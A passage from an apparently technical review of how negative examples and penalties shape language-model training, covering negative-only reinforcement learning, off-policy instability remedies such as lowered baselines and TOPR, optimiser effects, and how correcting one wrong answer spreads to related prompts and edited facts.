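The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or reason at length first in a "thinking" mode. The researchers trained and tested it with thinking switched off. Before this training, the model had a pass@1 of 94.5% on MATH in thinking mode, so it already had the ability to solve most of the problems. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode up to 94.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Positive-only training didn't improve it at all and made pass@k significantly worse on MATH and AMC23.

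### Why penalties can raise accuracy

Penalties alone can help because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of correct ones. For a given problem, let P be the total probability of all correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' starting formulas, positive-only training maximises P, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of wrong answers, which is 1 − P. These goals are the same, so their gradients are identical.

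In the Australian example, with η = 1, either method raises Canberra's logit by 0.16 on average over the answers the model might sample, and lowers Sydney's by 0.14, Melbourne's by 0.016 and Perth's by 0.004. Positive-only training takes a large step towards Canberra in the one case in five when the model gives that answer, while negative-only training takes smaller steps towards it in the other four.

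Sampling can explain why the two methods had such different effects on pass@256. In practice, training draws a few answers to each problem instead of averaging over every possible one, and here it also made several updates from each batch. If a problem has two correct solution methods and the model happens to sample only the first, a positive-only step makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The first is then more likely to appear in the next batch and be reinforced again. Penalties tend to even out such chance differences, because a mistake sampled more often than expected loses more probability and becomes rarer.

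The two methods also update on different problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and positive-only training then does nothing for that problem. Positive-only training keeps updating on problems that the model already solves every time, while negative-only training stops, which Zhu and colleagues regard as protection against overfitting. They also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy fell fast under positive-only training and stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

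According to the same paper, rewarding entropy to increase variety is a poor substitute for penalising mistakes. An entropy reward makes likely tokens less probable, whether or not they are right, and very unlikely ones more probable, whereas a penalty on a mistake favours alternatives that are already likely.

The main limitation of penalising mistakes alone is that a right answer with almost no probability gains very little. The average push on the logit of a single right answer is P(1 − P), where P is its probability. This is 0.16 when P is 0.20 but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. Positive-only training gives the same small average push, but a single lucky correct sample in the batch raises its own logit by almost a full unit. Penalising mistakes, however many, doesn't identify the answer that should replace them.

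### Weaker models and harder tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested how far the result carries over. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics or logic puzzles, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. They then repeated the training with only one kind of answer. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems. SynLogic contains 35 types of computer-generated puzzle, and Operation is part of another reasoning test. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

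| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Negative-only | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Penalties alone produced no improvement on the SynLogic puzzles, which the models almost never solved before training. Positive-only training achieved more than half of the gain from full training. These results would be expected if penalising one wrong answer mainly makes other wrong answers more likely.

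Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already good at the task, measured by its pass@k before training. But they class Llama on mathematics as a weak match between model and task, and negative-only training still raised its score by 4.4 points, more than positive-only training did. Perhaps the model only needs to succeed sometimes for negative-only training to work.

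Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. They doubt this explains the results, because the methods they tested also helped on Operation, where they found no sign of leaked questions. But on Operation, negative-only training gave Llama less than half the gain of full training. Zhu and colleagues' AIME 2025 scores are better evidence against leakage, because that contest took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released. Negative-only training raised pass@1 there from 6.1% to 10.0%, nearly as much as GRPO did.

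A strong starting model is not enough either. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared three models:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of answer alone, but improved more with both. Negative-only training kept its pass@32 level with DAPO's and didn't raise it further.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a larger model, got worse with either kind alone. It improved steadily only with both, although it was by far the best of the three at mathematics.
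- Qwen3-8B-Base failed in a different way with each kind. Under negative-only training its reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and it ended up producing garbled text. Under positive-only training it stopped reasoning and guessed the answer.

The text becomes garbled because each penalty moves some probability away from the words the model has just used, including ordinary ones, and nothing in the training moves that probability back towards sensible text. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version, a noticeable decline after hundreds of negative-only updates. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps of 16 updates each, or 4,800 updates in total, so the two groups may have observed the same problem at different stages.

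The guessing is consistent with other evidence on positive-only training. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) found that GRPO did worse without its negative updates. In a model with half a billion parameters, removing them made both the reward and the length of the answers collapse within 20 training steps. On arithmetic puzzles, models trained without negative updates gave answers with no working. Positive-only training rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful solution and does not penalise wrong guesses.

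These results bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises recent studies as showing that it mostly amplifies what a model could already do, and that the untrained model solves more problems than the trained one when enough samples are drawn. Negative-only training largely avoided that loss in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But pass@256 on MATH was 96.9% both before and after training, which is no sign of new ability, and they describe the method as refining existing knowledge.

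### How much weight mistakes should get

If right and wrong answers are both useful for training, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each. The weighted variant tied for the best pass@1 on MATH, and its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the untrained model's. Unlike negative-only training, it did not decline over long runs. A small reward for right answers seems to be enough to prevent that decline.

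Tang and colleagues tested this variant on their three models and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Its average score was 2.0 to 2.8 points above GRPO's and about one point above DAPO's. They also varied the weights on right and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training depended mainly on the ratio between the two, and giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best. That is a much milder imbalance than the one-to-ten ratio that Zhu and colleagues used.

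Choosing which tokens to emphasise helped more. Penalising the likelier tokens of wrong answers kept the model's predictions varied, while penalising the unlikely ones narrowed them, as the squeezing effect would suggest. The resulting method, A3PO, starts by doubling the weight on the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least probable fifth in right ones, then phases out the extra weight over the first 200 steps. It scored 2.5 to 3.4 points above the weighted variant. Each method's scores come from the saved version of the model that did best on the same five benchmarks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

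A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but open-ended questions have no such clear line between right and wrong. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions from patients. The model wrote four answers to each question, and those that scored below the group's mean counted as negative. The score combined the answer's format, its overlap in wording with a reference answer, its relevance to that reference, and another model's judgement of the reasoning.

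Which kind of training did better depended on the measure. On a dataset of general medical dialogues, the judge model gave positive-only training 0.78 out of 1, GRPO, which uses both kinds of answer, 0.65, and negative-only training 0.54. For overlap with the reference answers, positive-only training scored lowest, at 0.15, while the other two scored about 0.19, with negative-only training slightly ahead. Averaged over all measures, GRPO tied with positive-only training on the dialogues and came first on a second dataset, made up of urology questions. Training on one kind of answer alone therefore usually did worse on average than training on both, though a developer who looked only at the judge's scores for the dialogues would have dropped the negative answers.

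Zeng and colleagues also tried different weights, and on the urology questions the best results came when negative answers had five times the weight of positive ones. They treat this as a general finding, but on their second dataset the highest relevance score came at a ratio of one to ten, and one of the two settings with a ratio of one to five scored below equal weights. These comparisons leave out the judge's score, on which negative-only training had done worst. Some of the differences may be noise, since two GRPO results on the urology questions with the same weights differ by 0.011 in overlap.

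EAPO varies the weight on positive answers, multiplying it by the model's current entropy divided by its entropy at the start of training. Positive answers therefore count for less when the model's answers become too uniform, and for more when they become too scattered. This kept the entropy stable, whereas fixed weights let it collapse or grow. EAPO's average score on the urology questions was only slightly higher, at 0.664 compared with 0.662 for negative-only training and 0.661 for the weighted variant, so the main reason to use it is stability.

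### Do negative examples steer a model to a target?

In Zhu and colleagues' explanation, penalties instruct a model indirectly, since pushing it away from mistakes guides it towards particular alternatives. Wang and colleagues tested whether this guidance lasts over a whole training run, and whether it survives when positive examples are present too. Their method, endpoint probing, measures whether each update moved the model towards its endpoints, the responses it gives once training is finished.

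For a copy of the model saved earlier in training, they compute two gradients, one for a loss that is low when the endpoints are likely and one for the part of the training loss they want to examine. The score is the dot product of the two:

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L.

A small step on that part of the loss would make the endpoints more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Gradients add, so the score of the whole loss is the sum of the scores of its positive and negative parts. Tracking the endpoints' probability alone could not separate the effects of the two parts. To check the approximation, the researchers took actual single steps with DPO and PPO and measured the change in the endpoint loss, which matched the scores almost perfectly.

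NPO's scores were positive throughout the 70 steps in which two small Llama models were trained to unlearn a set of invented facts. A positive score overall is almost guaranteed, because a finished model gives its own responses a high probability. Training must have raised that probability, and here only negative updates could have done so. Their staying positive throughout is more informative, because the updates could have changed direction during training. The scores don't show that the final model was good, since a model that moved from one wrong answer to another would also have positive scores.

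In DPO, on prompts from another dataset, the negative part of the loss pulled away from the endpoints early in training, and the positive part did so later. When Wang and colleagues removed either the negative part early in training or the positive part late in training, the trained model won a smaller share of comparisons. A part of the loss can therefore be useful even when it doesn't point toward where the model ends up, perhaps because it stops the other part from going too far.

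In PPO and GRPO, the negative part almost completely offset the positive part, and PPO's combined gradient was nearly at right angles to the endpoint gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part keeps the model trying alternatives instead of settling on answers that have already earned a reward. That fits the entropy measurements, but the probing scores cannot show whether the alternatives are better.

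Zhu and colleagues' negative-only results show what penalties can do by themselves, but they don't establish that penalties have the same effect in ordinary GRPO.

The probing results also suggest changing the balance between the positive and negative parts during training. Wang and colleagues' version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part. Their versions of PPO and GRPO weaken or strengthen the negative part, either by a constant factor or on a schedule. These variants had higher average scores than the standard methods on every model and task tested, with three runs each. The schedules differ between settings, so the results are better evidence for adjusting the balance than for any particular rule.

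### Penalising only the faulty step

All of these methods label a whole answer as right or wrong, but a wrong solution to a mathematics problem often begins with correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that this matters in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then used DPO to train the models on their own wrong solutions paired with correct ones. Ordinary pairing brought no improvement over supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

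Their alternative is to find the step where a solution goes wrong. The model continues the solution several times from each step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Suppose the chances after the four steps of a solution are 80%, 75%, 5% and 5%. The third step is the "first pit", the earliest point at which the chance is lowest. The rejected response keeps the opening steps and ends with the first pit, so training no longer penalises anything written after it.

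With this change, the models did as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions had only matched SFT on twice as many. The preference pairs still contained correct solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that negative examples alone would have been enough. But ordinary DPO also used correct solutions, which suggests that the gain came from where the researchers cut off the incorrect ones.

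Step-level negatives also correct a problem with training on positive examples. A solution can reach the right answer despite containing a wrong or irrelevant step, and a program that checks only the final answer will accept it. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted such steps into correct solutions, training on them made the model worse than it was after SFT. Sampling continuations from each step identifies the bad ones, because the model usually goes on from them to a wrong answer. This requires much more sampling, since every step of every wrong solution needs its own set of continuations.

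*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. In Deng and colleagues' GRPO experiments, however, penalising near misses did the most damage to correct answers, because the two share so much text. Near misses are therefore most useful when the penalty falls only on the faulty step.

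## When does training on negative examples become unstable?

Zhu and colleagues' negative-only runs penalised answers the model had recently written. Training repeatedly on a stored set of wrong answers is riskier, because the loss keeps falling as those answers become less likely, even after the model has stopped giving them.

### Why the push doesn't stop

Each step against Sydney lowers its logit by η(1 − p), which approaches η as p approaches zero. With η = 1, five steps took Sydney from 0.70 to 0.02. Ten steps take it to about one in a million and fifteen to less than one in ten billion, with each further step lowering the logit by about one unit. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever training keeps reusing a single negative example, the example's probability falls exponentially while the push on its logit levels off instead of fading.

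The runaway does no harm on this one prompt, since Canberra ends up with nearly all the probability. But in a language model, every extra step changes parameters that all other prompts share. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as increasingly negative logits and, eventually, degenerate text.

On-policy training seldom keeps penalizing an answer that has become rare, because the model seldom generates it. Training on stored answers can keep penalizing the same answer however rare it has become in the model's output, because it stays in the dataset. Much reinforcement learning falls between these cases. Developers make several updates from each batch or have some machines generate answers while others train, so some answers come from an earlier version of the model.

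### When positive examples hold the model in place

Most training sets also contain positive examples, which pull the model back. Huo and colleagues work out when that pull is enough to keep training stable. Let ρ be the total weight on negative examples divided by the total weight on positive ones. If ρ is below 1, training on fixed data can settle at a stable point. This point lies beyond the average positive example, on the side away from the negative ones, at a distance of ρ/(1 − ρ) times the gap between the positive and negative averages. The distance equals the gap at ρ = 0.5 and is nine times the gap at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the model drifts without settling. Above 1, no learning rate gives a stable end point, and a smaller one only delays the instability.

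Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the logit of an answer that appears only as a negative example keeps falling without limit relative to the others, even when ρ is below 1. The other answers' probabilities can still settle.

Many reinforcement learning methods have ρ = 1 because they subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The mean is −0.5, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.5 and each wrong one a weight of −0.5. The two right answers and the six wrong ones then have equal total weights of 3, ignoring sign. This balance is harmless with fresh samples, but with stored answers it puts training at the boundary of instability.

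### Shifting the baseline

The baseline, V, is the amount that a method subtracts from each reward. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) lowers it. The paper's method, AsymRE, multiplies the gradient of each stored answer's log-probability by r − V, where r is the reward. In the example, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights to 1.6 and −0.4 and the totals to 3.2 and 2.4, so ρ drops to 0.75.

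Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every stored answer, right or wrong. The added weight is equivalent to SFT on those answers, so it pulls the current model back towards the older model that generated them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) writes the AsymRE loss as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of the older model. Le Roux and colleagues derive the same pull and show that raising the baseline pushes the current model away from the older one.

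Arnal and colleagues also calculate where training ends if every answer has its own logit. For a baseline below the mean reward, the final probability of answer y is

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (mean reward − V),

where μ(y) is the probability under the older model and the number τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the older model solved a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and otherwise failed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5.

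| Baseline | First correct method | Second correct method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Wrong answers disappear in every row, but a higher baseline also removes a correct method. Losing that method may do no harm on a single problem, though Arnal and colleagues argue that it harms a language model, which needs varied answers to handle many different problems.

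They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, replacing the stored answers only every 250 steps. Training accuracy tended to improve as the baseline rose towards the group mean, but collapsed once the baseline reached or passed the mean. All seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, but only near the end of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. Training stayed stable with the baseline 0.1 lower.

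*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, October 2026) gave the shift a firmer theoretical basis. It shows that subtracting the group mean is not generally sound on stored data, since even a model that already had the best possible policy could move away from it. One remedy is to weight each whole answer by its current probability divided by its original one, but these weights vary enormously for long answers. The other is to penalize moving away from a reference model and use a suitable baseline, and the group mean then works.

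Cao and colleagues prove that, with that penalty in place, lowering the baseline makes training pessimistic, meaning that it favours a model that does well even under the least favourable estimate of rewards that fits the data. Their performance guarantee then requires the stored answers to cover only the behaviour one wants to match, rather than everything the model might learn to do. The theory supports lowering the baseline but doesn't directly explain why 0.1 worked, because the shift in the proof shrinks as the dataset grows and Arnal and colleagues' main experiments had no such penalty.

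### Fading the push on old mistakes

Lowering the baseline weakens the push against every wrong answer from the start. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) weakens it only for those that have already become less likely. Right answers keep their full weight, while each wrong answer's weight is multiplied by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1).

If a wrong answer is now a tenth as likely as when the older model wrote it, the push against it is a tenth as strong. The answer's probability therefore keeps falling, but more and more slowly, as it does with on-policy sampling. After 100 such steps against "Sydney", its probability is still about 0.4%, whereas ten steps without this scaling cut it to one in a million. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, with the scaling, the training objective can no longer improve without limit.

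"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" compares its method, TOPR, with other ways of training Llama 3 8B on stored answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output contained no recognisable answer. With PPO, it stopped improving because PPO's clipping removes the gradient from answers whose probability has moved too far. DPO did better but fell well short of TOPR. Training on right answers alone was stable but less accurate than TOPR.

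TOPR worked best when right answers had only 10 to 20% of the total weight, but AsymRE collapsed when right answers had half or less. This makes sense because TOPR's push against a wrong answer fades as training succeeds. AsymRE's push doesn't fade, so the negative side has to stay weaker throughout training.

TOPR still begins by pushing at full strength against a wrong answer that was already improbable, which is where squeezing is worst. Huo and colleagues' method, DRPO, instead sets the weight by the answer's current probability. It leaves the push unchanged above a threshold and weakens it as the probability falls further below.

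Researchers compared several methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on one fixed set of right and wrong answers.

| Method | Solved in one of eight attempts | Valid arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| AsymRE | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| A variant of TOPR | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 66.2% |
| DRPO | 15.7% | 99.4% |

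DPO was the only method that badly damaged the model's ability to write a valid expression, even though it started from a model with extra SFT. DRPO's lead over the other two is small. In a separate tuning experiment with two runs per setting, training on right answers alone reached 14.0%, so negative examples added less than two percentage points. Preventing damage is a stronger reason to use fading than these small gains.

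### Stale answers and mismatched samplers

TOPR requires the probability each answer had under the older model that wrote it. This is awkward to record when separate machines write answers and train, and Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, look for a method that doesn't need it. They measure an answer's scale, S, as the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is a token's probability under the current model. Wrong answers written by an older model can have a much larger S than right ones, so the negative part of the loss dominates even when the advantages sum to zero.

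Their simplest remedy multiplies the weight of every wrong answer by a fixed number below one, which substantially improved stability. ASymPO instead divides each answer's weight by its S. If a wrong answer's tokens have a typical probability of one in a thousand, S is 6.9 and the push against that answer falls to about a seventh. But if its tokens are all close to certain, S is near zero, so the push becomes much stronger.

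Training can also become unstable without negative examples. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, using answers from a slightly altered copy of the model. The copy stayed fixed in offline training and followed the model's updates in online training. Offline training was stable only with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which never train the model away from an answer. Online training was least stable with those rewards and most stable when the researchers subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward, which gives some answers negative weights.

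Marek and Ryabinin attribute the offline failures to log-probabilities that can fall without limit, but they rely on earlier work for that explanation and don't test it. They attribute the online failures to the model drifting towards the copy. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, and the copy gives Sydney a probability of 0.72 when the model gives it 0.70. Training pulls the model towards 0.72. The copy then takes on the model's new parameters with the same distortion and moves to about 0.74, so the model never catches up. If the copy stayed fixed, the model would settle at 0.72. Subtracting the group mean weakens the drift because it brings the average reward close to zero.

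The proposed remedy, score centering, calculates the expected drift after each piece of text and subtracts it. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a copy that used very coarse number formats, score centering reached 30% accuracy, compared with 12% for the best alternative. This is strong evidence that drift caused the online failures. The rounding was deliberately severe, though, and with milder rounding even the uncorrected method trained stably. When the copy received the model's parameters only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with weights that compare current and old probabilities.

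### A length penalty on wrong answers

Online training can also collapse because of how a method scales its rewards. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to shorten the reasoning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Right answers earned a bonus for brevity, and the researchers varied the weight of a length-dependent penalty on wrong answers. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% on a mathematics test and used 5,553 tokens per answer.

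| Training step | No penalty, first run | No penalty, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 88.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| 800 | 87.0% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 59.6% | 65.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Tokens per answer at step 1,200 | 2,255 | 591 | 901 | 991 | 1,453 |

Every run with a length penalty collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without one. Lee and colleagues blame the way GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of their lengths. With two wrong answers, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the lengths differ by a thousand tokens or by one. Multiplying the penalty by ten doesn't change the advantages in such a group, which would explain why even a weight of 0.01 could matter.

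The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. It had one run at each non-zero penalty weight, and one run without a penalty collapsed as early as any of the penalised runs. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of the penalty, all three penalised runs would still collapse one time in eight. The explanation also assumes that long wrong answers are penalised most heavily, but the published formula penalises short ones most. The paper attributes the collapse without a penalty to the brevity bonus, which could also have contributed to the other three.

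### Learning rate, clipping and the optimiser

Gradient clipping scales a gradient down when its length exceeds a limit. This limits the size of each step, but the steps can still add up. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with a version that weights all answers by π/μ, with no upper cap on the weight. With a clipping limit of 1.0 and about a third of the answers wrong, the uncapped version was just as accurate as TOPR, although its gradients kept growing. They then raised the limit to 100 and the share of wrong answers to 60%. TOPR still improved on the original model, but the uncapped version made it worse. Clipping had probably been masking the instability, though the second test also changed the share of wrong answers.

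The optimiser may matter too. Adam, the usual choice for language models, differs from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in moving each parameter by

η m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 therefore moves about as far per step as one with a steady gradient of 0.1.

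The formula suggests two problems for negative examples, though both are inferences, not experimental results. First, if a loss contains only negative examples, multiplying it by 0.1 should hardly slow training. Second, when TOPR or NPO reduces the gradient from an old mistake, √v also shrinks, which could partly restore the step size. Positive examples in the same batch would limit this by keeping √v large. TOPR's experiments used Adafactor, which rescales gradients in a similar way, so the effect evidently does not ruin training on a mixture of right and wrong answers.

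*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, in ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning. On mathematics, SGD had the higher average score in five of six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, although it needed a much larger learning rate. Adam's rescaling seems unnecessary in that setting. Because training used fresh right and wrong answers together, the result doesn't show whether SGD would be safer on a stored set of mistakes.

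Work on unlearning compares optimisers more directly on negative updates. *SOUL* (2024) reported better unlearning with a second-order optimiser, which takes account of how the loss curves, but did not comprehensively test whether the results would last. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to remove news articles and Harry Potter books from two models. The second-order optimiser Sophia, ordinary Adam, and two versions of Adam with less precise gradients all suppressed the material about equally well. When the models were then compressed by rounding their parameters to four bits, the most material returned after Sophia, and more returned after ordinary Adam than after its least precise version. Gradient-free methods, which estimate a direction by changing the parameters and comparing losses, suppressed less but held up well against later changes. These tests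 measured how long suppression lasted, so they don't show which optimiser best prevents collapse during training.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) applied a gradient-free method called ComPO to preference pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. ComPO improved on existing preference methods across several model families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less likelihood displacement.

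ComPO requires the preferred response to gain probability, a safeguard that DPO lacks. This probably doesn't remove the underlying problem, because a change can still count as a success when it lowers the probability of a rejected response that was already negligible. Chen and colleagues limited how far the model could move from its reference in an online version, but testing directly whether the problem remains would require reusing the same pairs long after the model had stopped giving the rejected responses.

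## Does suppressing one wrong answer remove related errors?

Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, a correction can change its answers to questions that were not in the training data. A developer who trains a model not to call Sydney the capital of Australia wants the correction to hold in other wordings and in questions that depend on the answer. But the model should still name Sydney when asked for Australia's largest city.

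### How an update on one prompt reaches another

Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step into three factors. If x is the training prompt and x′ is another prompt, then to a first approximation

change in log-probabilities on x′ = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

Ren calls G the prediction gap. It is the difference between the model's probabilities on x and a prediction that puts all the probability on the trained token, with the sign reversed for a negative example. G produces the push on the logits, such as the −0.30 on Sydney's logit in the first training step against Sydney.

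K is the similarity. It multiplies the gradients of the logits on x′ by those on x, so it is large when the logits on both prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. A is the normalisation, which converts changes in logits to changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change from each one.

The similarity is easiest to see if training changes only the unembeddings and leaves the rest of the model fixed. A token's logit on x is then the dot product of its unembedding u(v) with the hidden embedding h(x). A gradient step moves the unembedding along h(x) by some amount c(v):

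u(v) ← u(v) + c(v) h(x).

The token's logit changes by c(v)‖h(x)‖² on the training prompt and by c(v) h(x) · h(x′) on the other prompt. Therefore

change on x′ = change on x × h(x) · h(x′) / ‖h(x)‖².

The fraction on the right measures how similar the two prompts are. It is 1 for the training prompt itself and 0 for a prompt whose hidden embedding is at right angles to the training prompt's.

The table applies this to the step against Sydney. The similarities are invented, as are the starting probabilities.

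| Prompt | Similarity | Change in Sydney's logit, one step | Probability of Sydney before | Probability of Sydney after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" (training prompt) | 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| "Australia's capital city is called" | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "The largest city in Australia is" | 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| "Sydney is the capital of" | 0.05 | −0.015 | about 0 | about 0 |

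Performance on the paraphrase improves almost as much as on the training prompt, with Canberra reaching a probability of 0.85. But the same training steps make the model answer the question about the largest city incorrectly, which it used to get right. If Melbourne started at 0.15, Canberra at 0.03 and Perth at 0.02, Melbourne rises to 0.45 and becomes the most likely answer.

The model's output on the reversed prompt hardly changes. Even much greater similarity between the prompts wouldn't help, because the training made "Sydney" less likely, and the wrong completion here is "Australia". One correction can therefore miss related errors and also affect prompts it shouldn't.

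Because of normalisation, the effect of a given change in logits depends on the starting probabilities. If the model had initially assigned 0.99 to Sydney as the largest city, 0.006 to Melbourne and 0.002 to each of the other two, five steps would have reduced Sydney's probability to 0.86. Right answers that the model gives confidently can withstand more of this interference than those it barely prefers.

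A real update also changes the layers below the unembeddings. K then becomes a matrix, so training against Sydney can change Melbourne's logit directly, and the hidden embeddings also shift. Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this assumption on language models and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training that network on a 4 also made it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike.

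### Rephrasings of a rejected response

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, training against a rejected response also made other wordings of it less likely, though the effect was weaker. Rephrasings of rejected responses, written by ChatGPT, lost probability more slowly than the rejected responses themselves but consistently faster than rephrasings of preferred responses. Neither set of rephrasings was in the training data. The comparison with preferred responses is needed because squeezing made nearly all the tracked responses less likely, so a drop in the rejected rephrasings alone wouldn't show that the correction had carried over.

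A model's measure of similarity may differ from a person's. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on different kinds of response and found that all the responses written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another, however much they differed in meaning. If a developer's rejected responses all come from one chatbot, training could push the model away from that chatbot's style as well as its mistakes.

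Positive examples also affect answers to other questions. As SFT went on, the model became more likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the false statements that appear after fine-tuning. Similarly, a correction that raises the probability of "Canberra" for one prompt might make the model wrongly answer "Canberra" more often for others.

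### Facts that follow from a corrected fact

Some questions depend on the corrected fact without mentioning it. For example, the city where an ambassador to Australia would probably live depends on which city is the capital. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. An edit gives the model more information than a negative example does, because it supplies the new answer.

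Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes when one fact in a model is edited. A model edited to say that Lionel Messi has joined a new team, for example, should also change its answer about which league he plays in. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits, each with questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited one. The researchers counted only edits that had taken effect and questions that the model could answer beforehand.

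Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model. Edits carried over to other names for the same subject with at least 87% accuracy. On GPT-2, however, accuracy was only 27 to 39% for logical consequences and 17 to 38% for questions that combined the edit with a fact about the new answer. The edits also disturbed facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, and GPT-2 still gave only 34 to 39% of those tested correctly.

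When an edited model failed, it usually didn't give the old answer. In 200 failures of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with a method called ROME, the original answer appeared in about a fifth. In 45% the model gave no real answer, with text such as "unknown", and in the rest it produced something wrong or unrelated. Putting the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the same model. The model could evidently reason from the new fact when it was in the prompt, but changing the parameters did not make the fact available in the same way.

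Those models are now old, but ordinary training had the same weakness with a newer, though small, model. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model new facts from RippleEdits and separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the new fact from those whose answer doesn't. The last column covers facts that should not change. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

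| Method | Answer stated in the new fact | Answer implied by the new fact | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
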